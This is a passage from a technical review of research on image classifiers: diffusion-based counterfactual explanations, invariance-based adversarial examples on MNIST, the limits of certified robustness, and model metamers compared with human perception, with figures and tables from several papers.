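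If adding flowers but no bee to a picture makes a classifier label it "bee", and people still give it its original label, the picture is an adversarial input even though the change is visible. It may be more useful to a developer than a picture with a convincing bee added, which wouldn't reveal a fault in the classifier.

### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, dispense with the robust helper. Their method, ACE, searches for the x′ that minimises

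L(F(x′), y′) + λ·d(x′, x)

where L is the classifier's loss for the target class y′ and F is a filter that adds a little noise to x′ and removes it again with a diffusion model. For small photographs of faces, the filter uses 5 of the diffusion model's 50 steps. The attack is PGD, run for 50 rounds with no limit on distance, and it computes each gradient through the filter. If the filter would erase a faint pattern, that pattern can't lower the loss, so the attack has to find changes that survive.

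The filter can also alter irrelevant parts of a picture, such as the hairstyle when the aim is to change a smile. A second stage marks the regions that changed most, repaints them with the diffusion model and restores the original everywhere else.

ACE changed a smile classifier's answer on more than 99% of faces. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, its success rate ranged from 47% to 97%, depending on the pair and the distance measure, and Jeanneret and colleagues consider generating counterfactuals for such complex photographs an unsolved problem. They also found that standard FID gives overly favorable scores to methods that leave most pixels unchanged. When they computed FID between separate halves of the data, one version of ACE no longer scored better than DiME, their earlier diffusion method, for the age attribute on high-resolution faces.

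They then checked some of the explanations in real life. Many of the images that turned "young" into "old" contained a frown, so they photographed someone before and after frowning, and the classifier's prediction changed. Other images suggested that the smile classifier relied on high cheekbones and red cheeks. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence.

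### Which model does the picture explain?

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to generative methods because they use one opaque model to explain another. This makes it hard to know whether a visible feature comes from the classifier's boundary, what the generator learned about realistic images, or the search for a counterfactual. For example, if a classifier recognises bees only by their black and yellow stripes, a diffusion model trained on photographs might complete the stripes into a whole insect, wrongly suggesting that the classifier also relies on wings.

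Augustin and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Their diffusion model was trained without class labels, so it can't be conditioned on a class such as "bee". The cone keeps each guiding step close to the gradient of the classifier being explained. When they combined three ordinary classifiers with three different robust helpers, changing the helper altered the pictures about as little as changing the random seed.

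Counterfactual images would be a poor guide to how a classifier behaves if the helper supplied everything a viewer notices, and the test of different angles suggests that the helper supplies much of it.

With a cone of 15° or less, the images often showed no features of the target class. At 30° or more, they all did. If the gradients of the classifier and the helper are nearly perpendicular, the helper contributes about 7% of the direction's squared length at 15° and 25% at 30°. The classifier assigns the finished image to the target class, but that doesn't establish which visible parts were necessary for that classification.

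The frown photographs are a better answer because they test the suspected cue without generated pixels. They involve very few people, but anyone with a camera can repeat this kind of check.

Kelly and colleagues don't use a generator. To explain why a classifier found no tumour in a brain scan, they take the most similar scan in which it did find one, and identify a minimal set of pixels that is enough for it to find the tumour. They then shift the values in a small patch of the first scan towards the values of those pixels, and enlarge the patch if the classifier still finds no tumour. On 560 scans, this changed the classifier's answer within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 85% of the time, and the altered scans were closer to the originals than those made by the generative methods they tested. One of those methods turned different scans into nearly identical pictures, which is consistent with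 the objection.

Kelly and colleagues don't require their patches to look like disease, since they want to expose the classifier's errors. But closeness alone can't distinguish an informative patch from an adversarial one. They also haven't yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a faithful counterfactual image meets three conditions: it is realistic, its close neighbours get the same new label, and the change runs at right angles to the classifier's local boundary. Adversarial noise can meet the last condition but fails the first. Nobody can check these conditions directly, so the paper uses substitutes such as the non-adversarial rate, which Bender and colleagues also use. They train a copy of the classifier on its answers, from different starting weights, and count how many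 of the images that changed the original's answer also change the copy's.

| Non-adversarial rate | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 98.0% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 80.4% | 64.1% | 52.3% | 97.8% |
| Smiling faces with a planted copyright tag | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| Tissue slides from two hospitals | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% |

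FastDiME is a faster version of DiME. SCE, Bender and colleagues' own method, searches with a smoothed copy of the classifier, so a test based on another copy probably favours it. Ordinary adversarial changes also often transfer between networks, so a high rate doesn't show that people would see the new class, although a low rate is a bad sign.

Their repair test is more convincing. They trained a classifier on pictures of squares in which the background brightness misleadingly predicted the class, then had a simulated user with perfect knowledge correct the training data using the explanations. Corrections based on SCE's images removed 93.4% of the classifier's errors. Corrections based on ACE's images removed none, and ACE had changed the classifier's answer on only 3.4% of the pictures. A real user would miss some of what the simulated user caught.

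Other recent methods use fewer extra models or change what they explain. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) drops the robust classifier and prunes the ordinary classifier's gradient instead, but keeps a diffusion model. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds a classifier into the diffusion model, which doesn't help someone who already has a separate classifier to explain. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) uses no classifier and swaps the features that distinguish two sets of images, such as scans of patients and healthy people. Because it uses no classifier, its images are less sensitive to a classifier's biases but can't reveal them.

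*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) risks hiding biases in a different way. It adds a penalty to an ACE-like search to discourage changes to features that correlate with the label without causing it. ACE had put dark patches on some women's chins to get them classified as "old", which Qiao and colleagues attribute to the link between beards and age in men. Their method avoids the patches and produces better-looking pictures, but if the classifier really does associate beards with age, the patches were evidence of that bias. As they strengthened the penalty, fewer images changed the classifier's answer, and they conclude that many of the earlier successes had depended on features that don't cause the label.

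### Meaningful features that robust models ignore

Using a robust classifier as a guide assumes that robustness removes only the features people can't see. Yeats, Darwin and colleagues found evidence against this in *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?* (2024). They used a diffusion model trained with class labels to turn 10,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs into 200,000 nearby images, two for each photograph and class. No classifier guided the changes, so the researchers could test many classifiers on the same images.

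They then trained networks to resist increasingly large ℓ2 changes. Clean test accuracy fell from 93.08% with ordinary training to 76.23% at a radius of 1 and 58.37% at a radius of 2. The robust networks were more likely to mislabel training photographs that had a close counterfactual, and the distance to the counterfactuals accounted for 39% of the variation in confidence (r² = 0.39). On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it accounted for 24%. When the diffusion model had changed an image's class, the robust networks often still gave the original label.

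Ilyas and colleagues had described non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. Yeats and colleagues conclude that these features overlap considerably with meaningful ones, so robust networks have to ignore some of what people see. On SVHN, many counterfactuals were at a distance of about 1 from their originals. Training collapsed at a radius of 0.5 or more, where the balls around two such images meet. Yeats and colleagues suspect that these distances and the collapse are connected.

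The weak point is that an ordinary classifier, rather than people, checked the new labels. It could have been responding to faint patterns that the diffusion model had added. Yeats and colleagues also saw the diffusion model fail on some house numbers. If people do agree with the new labels, the images to which the robust networks still gave the old labels are invariant inputs. A robust helper would then also steer a counterfactual search away from some small changes that people can see and the ordinary classifier uses.

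## Invariant inputs: changed digits that certified classifiers miss

Researchers found the invariant inputs described so far by accident. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues set out to make them deliberately, using a reversible network, which keeps all the information about an image that ordinary networks partly discard. The network turned an image with d pixel values into d numbers and used only some of them as class scores. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of an ordinary ResNet18.

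Running the network backwards from the class scores of one image and the ignored numbers of another produced an image that looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary network, ResNet152, so reversibility wasn't the cause.

Jacobsen and colleagues blamed the usual training loss, cross-entropy. It measures only how well a network predicts the label, so once a few features are enough, using the others doesn't lower the loss. To test this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, at a position that identified the class. When they removed the pixel from the test digits, an ordinary ResNet got 73.8% of them wrong and the reversible network 57.1%.

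The paper's remedy was to train a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to make it fail. This forces information about the class into the scores. The reversible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. When background textures, rather than a pixel, revealed the class, its error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%. The paper also reports a larger improvement of up to 38 percentage points, which seems to be measured against the ResNet.

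A geometric example from 2019 shows how a classifier that ignores some input dimensions can fail in both ways. Jacobsen and colleagues placed points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and asked a classifier which sphere each point was on. The classifier measured distance from the centre but ignored 10 of the dimensions. A point on the outer sphere becomes an adversarial example if it moves along the sphere into the ignored dimensions until the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere. A point on the inner sphere becomes an invariant example if it moves to the outer sphere through the ignored dimensions alone, because the classifier's answer stays the same. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so someone who tried only adversarial attacks on inner points would find nothing wrong.

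### Turning one digit into another

The images Jacobsen and colleagues made in 2018 could be any distance from the originals, so they didn't contradict any claims of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariant inputs inside the norm balls where classifiers were supposed to be robust. They chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which models had become robust at large radii, and many researchers considered it close to solved.

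Their ℓ0 attack tries to change as few pixels as possible:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and collect the training digits of every other class, leaving out the least typical 20%.
2. Rotate these by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, and shear and resize them. Pick the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, say a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
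4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
5. Use a generative network to estimate how plausible each candidate is as a digit of the new class, and choose one that needs few changes.

In their illustration, one cluster was enough to turn the 8 into a 3. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

The simpler ℓ∞ attack picks a target image from a similar-looking class, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves every pixel towards it by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Neither attack uses the classifiers under test, so the same digits can test any of them. One member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand in a pixel editor.

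The 40 raters each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and more than 90% agreed on the other two, so the alterations must have caused nearly all the disagreement about the altered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of raters agreed on a new label.

| Attack | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, limit 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
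| ℓ∞, limit 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 55% figure is uncertain. Tramèr and colleagues report 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107 out of 100. Jacobsen and colleagues, in their 2019 version of the same study, report 48, 34 and 18. Probably 48 digits passed the 70% rule, and 55 is the number for which a new label got the most votes, since both papers used that looser rule to choose digits for testing models. The same difference in rules may explain why, for the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, the 2019 text gives 14 changed digits and the table gives 21%.

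### Robust models and human labels

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six classifiers on the digits whose human labels had changed. Two were adversarially trained with PGD, one within an ℓ∞ ball and one within an ℓ2 ball. A third, ABS, learns to generate each class of digit and picks the class that best accounts for the image. Binary-ABS does the same after turning every pixel black or white. The ℓ0 sparse model uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels.

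In the table, "robust" is the share of digits for which a model keeps the original label under an ordinary adversarial attack. "Agrees" is the share of successfully changed digits to which the model gives the new human label.

| Model | Robust, ℓ0 (25 pixels) | Agrees, ℓ0 | Robust, ℓ∞ 0.4 | Agrees, ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 51% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 7% | 16% |
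| PGD, ℓ2 2 | 40% | 27% | 0% | 19% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 0% | 18% |
| ℓ0 sparse | 45% | 38% | 0% | 27% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 60% | 8% |

Every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. Binary-ABS, the only model with much robustness at ℓ∞ 0.4, gave the new human label 8% of the time. But three models with no robustness at that radius also did badly, so the table doesn't show a simple trade-off between the two kinds of error. The samples are also small. The last column covers only 37 digits, so the gap between 18% and 27% is about three digits.

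The choice of undefended model also matters. In the 2019 version, the undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 digits instead of 80%, slightly less often than ABS and the ℓ∞ PGD model did.

Tramèr and colleagues provided better evidence by varying only the training radius. They trained the same network design with ℓ∞ limits from 0 to 0.4, and networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the changed digits, with some effect even at small radii. Resistance to ordinary attacks mostly stopped at the training radius. For example, a network trained at 0.2 kept the original label for only 6% of digits under an attack at 0.3. But its excessive invariance extended beyond its training radius, since it still agreed with people less often than an undefended network on digits changed by 0.3 or more.

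### A valid certificate for the old label

A classifier can be very robust and still miss an obvious change. Suppose it turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white before reading the digit. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changing them by 0.4 has almost no effect on the black-and-white version. A person can easily see a stroke of brightness 0.4 on a black background, but the threshold erases it. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after thresholding.

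Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019 with a certificate for radius 0.4. The certificate proves that, for at least 87% of the test digits, the classifier gives the correct test label whenever no pixel has changed by more than 0.4.

On the 100 digits altered automatically within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4, the classifier's output matched the original test label 96% of the time, but matched the human raters' labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the raters' labels 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

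A model would get these scores by repeating the original label every time. People kept the original label for 63 of the automated digits and changed it for 37. For the hand-made digits, they kept it for 12% and changed it for 88%. At least 33 of the 37 automated digits must be invariant inputs, because the classifier gave a different label from the original on only four digits in the whole set. This count is more direct evidence than the agreement scores in the table, since a model that disagrees with people may have switched to a third class.

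The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier keeps the original label. When the raters see a different digit, that label is wrong by their standard but still counts towards the 87%.

The 12% is a worst case, not an estimate of how often the classifier would fail on ordinary handwriting, because a researcher chose each edit to change what people would see. But a certificate is supposed to cover the worst case, and an attacker could choose edits in the same way.

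### Why no radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the distance itself. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every input is closer to all the inputs of its own class than to any input of another class:

if O(x) = O(x₁) and O(x) ≠ O(x₂), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

The usual norms don't satisfy this. In one of the paper's ImageNet examples, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is almost invisible, but any radius large enough to include all of that noise also includes the pineapple image.

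In general, let x₂ be the closest input to x with a different human label, at distance ε*(x). If the distance is misaligned around x, some input x₁ with the same label as x is further away than x₂. Two things can happen when someone trains a model to be robust at radius ε:

- If ε is smaller than ε*(x), the ball contains neither x₁ nor x₂. The training does nothing to stop the model from getting x₁ wrong, so x₁ may be an adversarial input.
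- If ε is larger than ε*(x), the ball contains x₂. A model that is robust throughout the ball has to give x₂ the old label, so x₂ is an invariant input.

The second failure is certain, while the first is only possible. In the two-coordinate example, people label inputs by the sign of x₁ alone. The nearest minus inputs to (1, 1) are just over 1 away, and (1, −1), which people label plus, is 2 away. A ball of radius 2.1 around (1, 1) therefore includes both (1, −1) and the minus input (−0.1, 1). A model that copied the human rule would label both correctly, but it would not be robust at radius 2.1.

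A separate radius for each input would avoid the forced errors, but someone would have to find ε*(x) for every training image. Inputs like (1, −1) would also still lie outside the ball.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Under an aligned distance, any new input is closer to a labelled example of its own class than to one of any other class, so one labelled example per class is enough to classify every input correctly. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs that it puts in the same class and 1 between all others.

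This result is about perfect alignment. A distance that ranks most pairs of images the way people do could still be useful, and the proof doesn't establish how hard it is to find one.

### Features that are too robust

The certified classifier does well on ordinary test digits, so the features it relies on must predict the class in MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the data contain overly robust features, patterns that predict the label and survive changes large enough to alter which digit people see. Ilyas and colleagues described the opposite, non-robust features, which a tiny change can reverse.

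Their toy model contains both. Each input has a true class z, which is +1 or −1, and these coordinates:

- x₁ = z/2. People look only at its sign.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- x₃ to x_{d+2} are noisy, each with mean z/√d and variance k.

Across all the inputs people might encounter, k is large. At k = 100, x₂ matches the class 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless for predicting the class. Collecting a tidy dataset removes unusual cases, and the toy model represents this by lowering k to 1 + α for some small α. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

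A classifier that returns the sign of x₂ is therefore about 99% accurate on the dataset. Its robust accuracy is also about 99% when an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.99, since reversing the sign of x₂ takes a change of at least 1. But changing x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 reverses the human label, so every input that the classifier gets right has an invariant input within the ball.

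The most accurate classifier for the same dataset fails in the opposite way. It combines x₁ and x₂ with all the weak coordinates, so shifting every weak coordinate by an amount proportional to 1/√d can change its output. With 10,000 weak coordinates, each shift is on the order of 0.01, which is too small to change the human label.

MNIST is tidy in this sense, because its digits are centred and straightened and nearly all their pixels are black or white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as a possible overly robust feature. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects this count, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though probably not in handwriting generally. They don't show that any of their classifiers use this count. The certified classifier's accuracy is evidence that some overly robust features exist, but it doesn't identify them.

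The tidiness also makes training at such a large radius possible. Two digits of different classes almost always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so their ℓ∞ distance is close to 1 and balls of radius 0.4 around them don't overlap. A model can therefore keep each digit's original label throughout its ball and still fit almost all the training data.

### Adding the missing examples

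If overly robust features come from tidy data, making the data less tidy should reduce classifiers' reliance on them. In the toy model, randomising x₂ would force a classifier to use x₁. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attack that first rotated and shifted each digit slightly and then changed its pixels. These networks agreed with people more often than those trained on pixel changes alone, but at large radii they still agreed less often than an undefended network.

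In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried the more direct approach of training on invariant inputs. They first repeated the main comparison with their own network and the hand-made digits from the earlier study. The network agreed with people 80.0% of the time after ordinary training, but only 57.9% after adversarial training at 0.3.

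Rauter and colleagues then used the automated attack to make 500 new training digits. The algorithm gave each one the label of the original digit, which is wrong whenever the change makes people see a different digit. When they retrained the ordinary network on these labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. They instead asked ten people to label the 500 digits and used the most common answer for each.

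| Training | Unaltered digits | Under PGD at 0.3 | Hand-made invariant digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariant digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on one kind of example and then the other undid much of the robustness to PGD. Training on both at once was a better compromise, though the network still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. It reached 87% under PGD and 76% on the invariant digits at one point during this training, but the scores fluctuated, and choosing the best point afterwards makes a method look better than it is. The experiments also used only one small network and one automated attack.

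### Beyond digits

A change of 0.4 is 40% of the brightness range, while the CIFAR-10 benchmark allows only 8/255, or about 3%. Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive photographs suggest that even 8/255 can be too large to preserve the human label of some images. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. The results for MNIST networks trained at small radii don't rule out choosing a radius small enough to preserve every human label, because Tramèr and colleagues tested those networks on digits changed by much more than their training radii, where nobody had claimed they were robust.

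The safe radius seems to depend on the photograph. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that attacked images with low contrast start to look like another class after smaller changes than high-contrast ones do. In one example, a frog partly resembles a deer after a change of 16/255, but standard adversarial training would still label it a frog. When they increased the PGD training radius from 8/255 to 16/255, a network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 81.1% to 64.9%.

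Later in training, their own method alternates between two kinds of attack. The first keeps the LPIPS distance small, so that people would probably give the image its old label, and the method trains the network to keep its prediction. The second is unrestricted, and the method trains the network towards a mixture of its predictions for the original image and for a version that may have changed even more. With a large network, robust accuracy was 58.0% at 8/255 and 35.3% at 16/255, compared with 56.2% and 30.9% for a leading method. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was about 85% for both.

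The 16/255 test used gradient-free attacks, which tend to preserve the human label, so the method appears to make networks more robust on images whose label they should keep. The test doesn't show that networks change their answers where people do. Addepalli and colleagues used no human raters, and during training they used the network's own prediction in place of the human label.

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for invariant inputs much further from the original. They started from a photograph of a goose and moved step by step towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the part of the movement that would change a ResNet-50's confidence in "goose", then added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looked like the terrier, but the network still labelled it "goose"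 with high confidence. They did the same with many other pairs of ImageNet photographs.

This picture is an invariant input relative to the goose photograph and an ordinary adversarial input relative to the terrier photograph. Finding an adversarial input in an undefended network is no surprise. The new finding is that the network's confidence in the goose class averaged 0.96 along the straight line from the goose photograph to this picture.

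Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured confidence across triangles with the original photograph at one corner and two of these final pictures at the others. The average was 0.56 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for an adversarially trained one. They take this as evidence that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. But for DeiT, a different type of network, the average was lower with adversarial training (0.59) than with ordinary training (0.68). Many points in these triangles blend three photographs, and it isn't obvious what people would call them, so high confidence there isn't always a mistake.

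Another ImageNet study, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It searched for images that were as different as possible from a reference but still activated the same class output. Its 25 participants recognised the images made for an adversarially trained network more often than those made for an ordinary one. Neither study tests the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues derived, because neither confined its changes to a small norm ball.

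In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) turned CIFAR-10 photographs into coloured noise while the attacked network kept the original label with almost complete confidence. At the largest change, a second network recognised only 48.5% of the images. Five people in a pilot study also did worse than the attacked network. Adversarial training gave no protection, so we can't tell from this result whether robustness makes the problem worse.

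Under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, most of these images would not be invariant inputs, because people see no new class in them and O returns ⊥. Software might catch coloured noise because it is abnormal, whereas an invariant 4 looks like an ordinary 4. Borji found that detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of the images. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of normal photographs flagged all of them until Borji adapted the attack to evade it.

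## Model metamers: inputs that match inside a network but not to people

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same colour. Vision scientists use the word "metamers" for stimuli that differ physically but that people can't tell apart. Colour metamers exist because the eye has only three types of colour sensor, so any two lights that excite all three equally look alike.

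Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks that recognise images and speech. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity at a chosen layer of a network as a natural image or sound, whatever the input looks or sounds like to a person. This is a stricter requirement than the one for Borji's coloured noise, which only had to keep the network's label.

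### From noise to a match

To make a metamer of a photograph, Feather and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record A, the activity at the chosen layer.
2. Start from an image of random noise and record its activity, A′, at the same layer.
3. Compute the mismatch, ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖.
4. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, leaving the network itself alone.
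5. Record the new A′ and repeat from step 3, for 24,000 steps in all.

Nothing limits the distance from the photograph, and nothing pushes the image towards looking natural.

The match is never exact, so they kept only the metamers that passed two checks. First, the network's activity for the metamer and the original had to match better on three measures of similarity than its activity for randomly paired training examples, judged against a million such pairs. Second, the network had to give the metamer the same class as the original. This check removed very few images, because inputs that match closely at one layer usually match at later layers too.

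In the two-coordinate example, the model's sum x₁ + 2x₂ can serve as a layer. The sum at (1, 1) is 3, so every point on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 is a metamer of (1, 1). A search that starts from (−2, 1) moves straight towards this line and stops at (−1.4, 2.2), which people label minus. From (0, 0) it stops at (0.6, 1.2), which people label plus. The search never moves parallel to the line, because doing so wouldn't change the sum. In a real network, some of the starting noise can remain in the metamer for the same reason.

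### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs for ten networks trained to recognise objects. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people correctly categorised 89% of natural photographs.

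Metamers from the early layers closely resembled the original photographs. People were worse at recognising metamers from later layers and were near chance on those from the last layers, although the networks still classified these images as accurately as the originals. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on restyled photographs to reduce their reliance on texture.

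The speech experiment used two networks. People heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possibilities. They identified 86% of natural clips in the laboratory, but their recognition of metamers also fell sharply when the metamers were generated from late layers.

The strict test of a metamer is whether people can tell it from the original. Feather and colleagues instead tested whether people could recognize it, because a network trained only to name objects need not preserve every visible detail. This test is easier to pass, but metamers generated from late layers still failed it.

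In every image network tested, adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised the late-layer metamers less well than natural images. On MNIST, adversarial training had made networks more likely to miss that a digit had changed. But those tests used small changes designed to turn one digit into another, whereas metamers can be anywhere in the input space.

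Robustness itself may not make metamers more recognisable. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, though a sample this small could miss a modest link. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. People recognised metamers much more often from the version that blurred its internal signals before shrinking them than from the version whose first stage was modelled on the visual cortex.

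When a few strokes turn an 8 into a 3, people agree on the new class, but Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in people's answers for late-layer metamers. The metamers didn't consistently look like any other class, so most of them, like Borji's noise, are not invariant inputs. People relabeled the changed digits for training, but they can't do the same for these metamers because an image that looks like noise has no correct class.

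### What a layer discards

Any network that compresses its input has metamers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, give the number of independent directions in which a tiny change leaves a layer's activity the same as

d − r

where d is the number of input values and r is the rank of the layer's Jacobian, which is the number of independent input directions that do affect the layer. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and the last layer of ResNet50 before its class scores has 2,048. Its rank can't exceed 2,048, so at least 148,480 directions make no difference to it.

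A network that recognises a bear from any angle has to discard some information, so having metamers is not a fault in itself. The experiment tests whether people can also recognise things without that information. Because a later layer can't recover what an earlier one has lost, comparing metamers from different layers also helps to locate the loss. In the blurring version of AlexNet, for example, metamers from the middle layers were much more recognisable, but those from the final layers improved little.

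A late layer may still use the shape of the bear even though it responds the same way to a noise-like metamer in which people see no bear. In the two-coordinate example, the model uses x₁, yet (−1.4, 2.2) is a metamer of (1, 1) because a rise of 1.2 in x₂ makes up for a fall of 2.4 in x₁. If someone erased the bear from the photograph and changed nothing else, the layer might respond quite differently.

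Recognisable metamers don't prove much about a model either. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that just copied its input would have perfectly recognisable metamers, even though it couldn't recognise anything itself.

The researchers also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks mostly didn't recognise late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet50, and across all the networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Much of what makes a metamer unrecognisable therefore seems specific to one trained network rather than necessary for the task. People might have such quirks too, but nobody can check, because making a metamer this way requires access to the system's internal activity.

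### How the search affects the answer

The original photograph is a trivial metamer of itself, so every network has at least one metamer that people can recognise. Finding one that looks like noise proves that unrecognisable metamers also exist, but doesn't show how common they are. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample metamers evenly, which could distort comparisons between networks.

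Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, had already shown how much the choice of search matters. They minimised

‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖/‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

where x_t is the target photograph, x is the image being altered and g gives the layer's activity. The extra term R expresses a preference among images that match. They tried three versions:

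- **No preference (R = 0).** People judged whether each result looked more like the target or the noise it started from. They chose the target 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained ResNet50 and 5.3% of the time for an ordinary one.
- **A preference for smooth, natural-looking images.** Even the ordinary network's results now showed some of the target's colours and patterns.
- **A preference for images unlike the target, as measured by LPIPS.** Even the adversarially trained network's results looked nothing like the target.

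The same network can therefore appear to share people's perception or not, depending on R. The evidence for the third version is weaker because the surveys of people covered only the first. It consists of example pictures and scores on LPIPS, the measure that the search was designed to increase. The task given to people also matters. Telling whether an image is closer to a photograph or to noise is easier than naming the object, which could explain why adversarially trained networks did almost perfectly here but not in Feather and colleagues' experiment.

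Nanda and colleagues, like Feather and colleagues, recommend setting R, the term that favours natural images, to zero when comparing networks. This term can fill in what the layer has discarded, so the resulting image partly reflects the preference for natural images. When Feather and colleagues added a smoothness term for an ordinary AlexNet, its metamers became easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet.

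### Matching several networks at once

If unrecognisable metamers exploit the peculiarities of one network, matching several networks should rule many of them out. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rotating through a group of networks, altering an image for ten steps to match each one in turn. One group combined four convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patches.

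About 25 networks that had not been used in the search then classified the results. On average, they assigned 42% of late-layer metamers to the original class, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. However, they recognised only 48% of early-layer metamers, which are usually easy. The improvement also depended on the type of network used to make the metamers. Those made with a group of transformers, which relate distant parts of an image directly, were neither natural-looking nor easy to recognise. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks still often misclassified them.

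This supports the idea that networks have their own peculiarities. But it doesn't make any of the four networks more like people, because each still has all its unrecognisable metamers. Lukas and colleagues also didn't test whether people could recognise the images. People would plausibly do better on these images too, because people and other networks agreed closely in the earlier study, but that study used metamers of single networks.

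### Searching without gradients

Tausani and colleagues used a gradient-free search called Stretch-and-Squeeze to find very different images with the same class output. An image generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The search tries 50 lists at a time, favours the best and varies them, for up to 500 rounds. It can measure the difference from the reference image in the pixels or in the activity at a later stage of the network.

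They compared the results with metamers of the same 120 photographs. The table gives the percentage of images that other, adversarially trained networks put in the correct category out of 12. Guessing would give about 8%. These networks' accuracy tended to be higher when people's was higher.

| Chosen stage | Metamers, ordinary ResNet50 | Metamers, robust ResNet50 | Stretch-and-Squeeze, ordinary | Stretch-and-Squeeze, robust |
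|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 98.9% | 98.9% | 22.4% | 93.6% |
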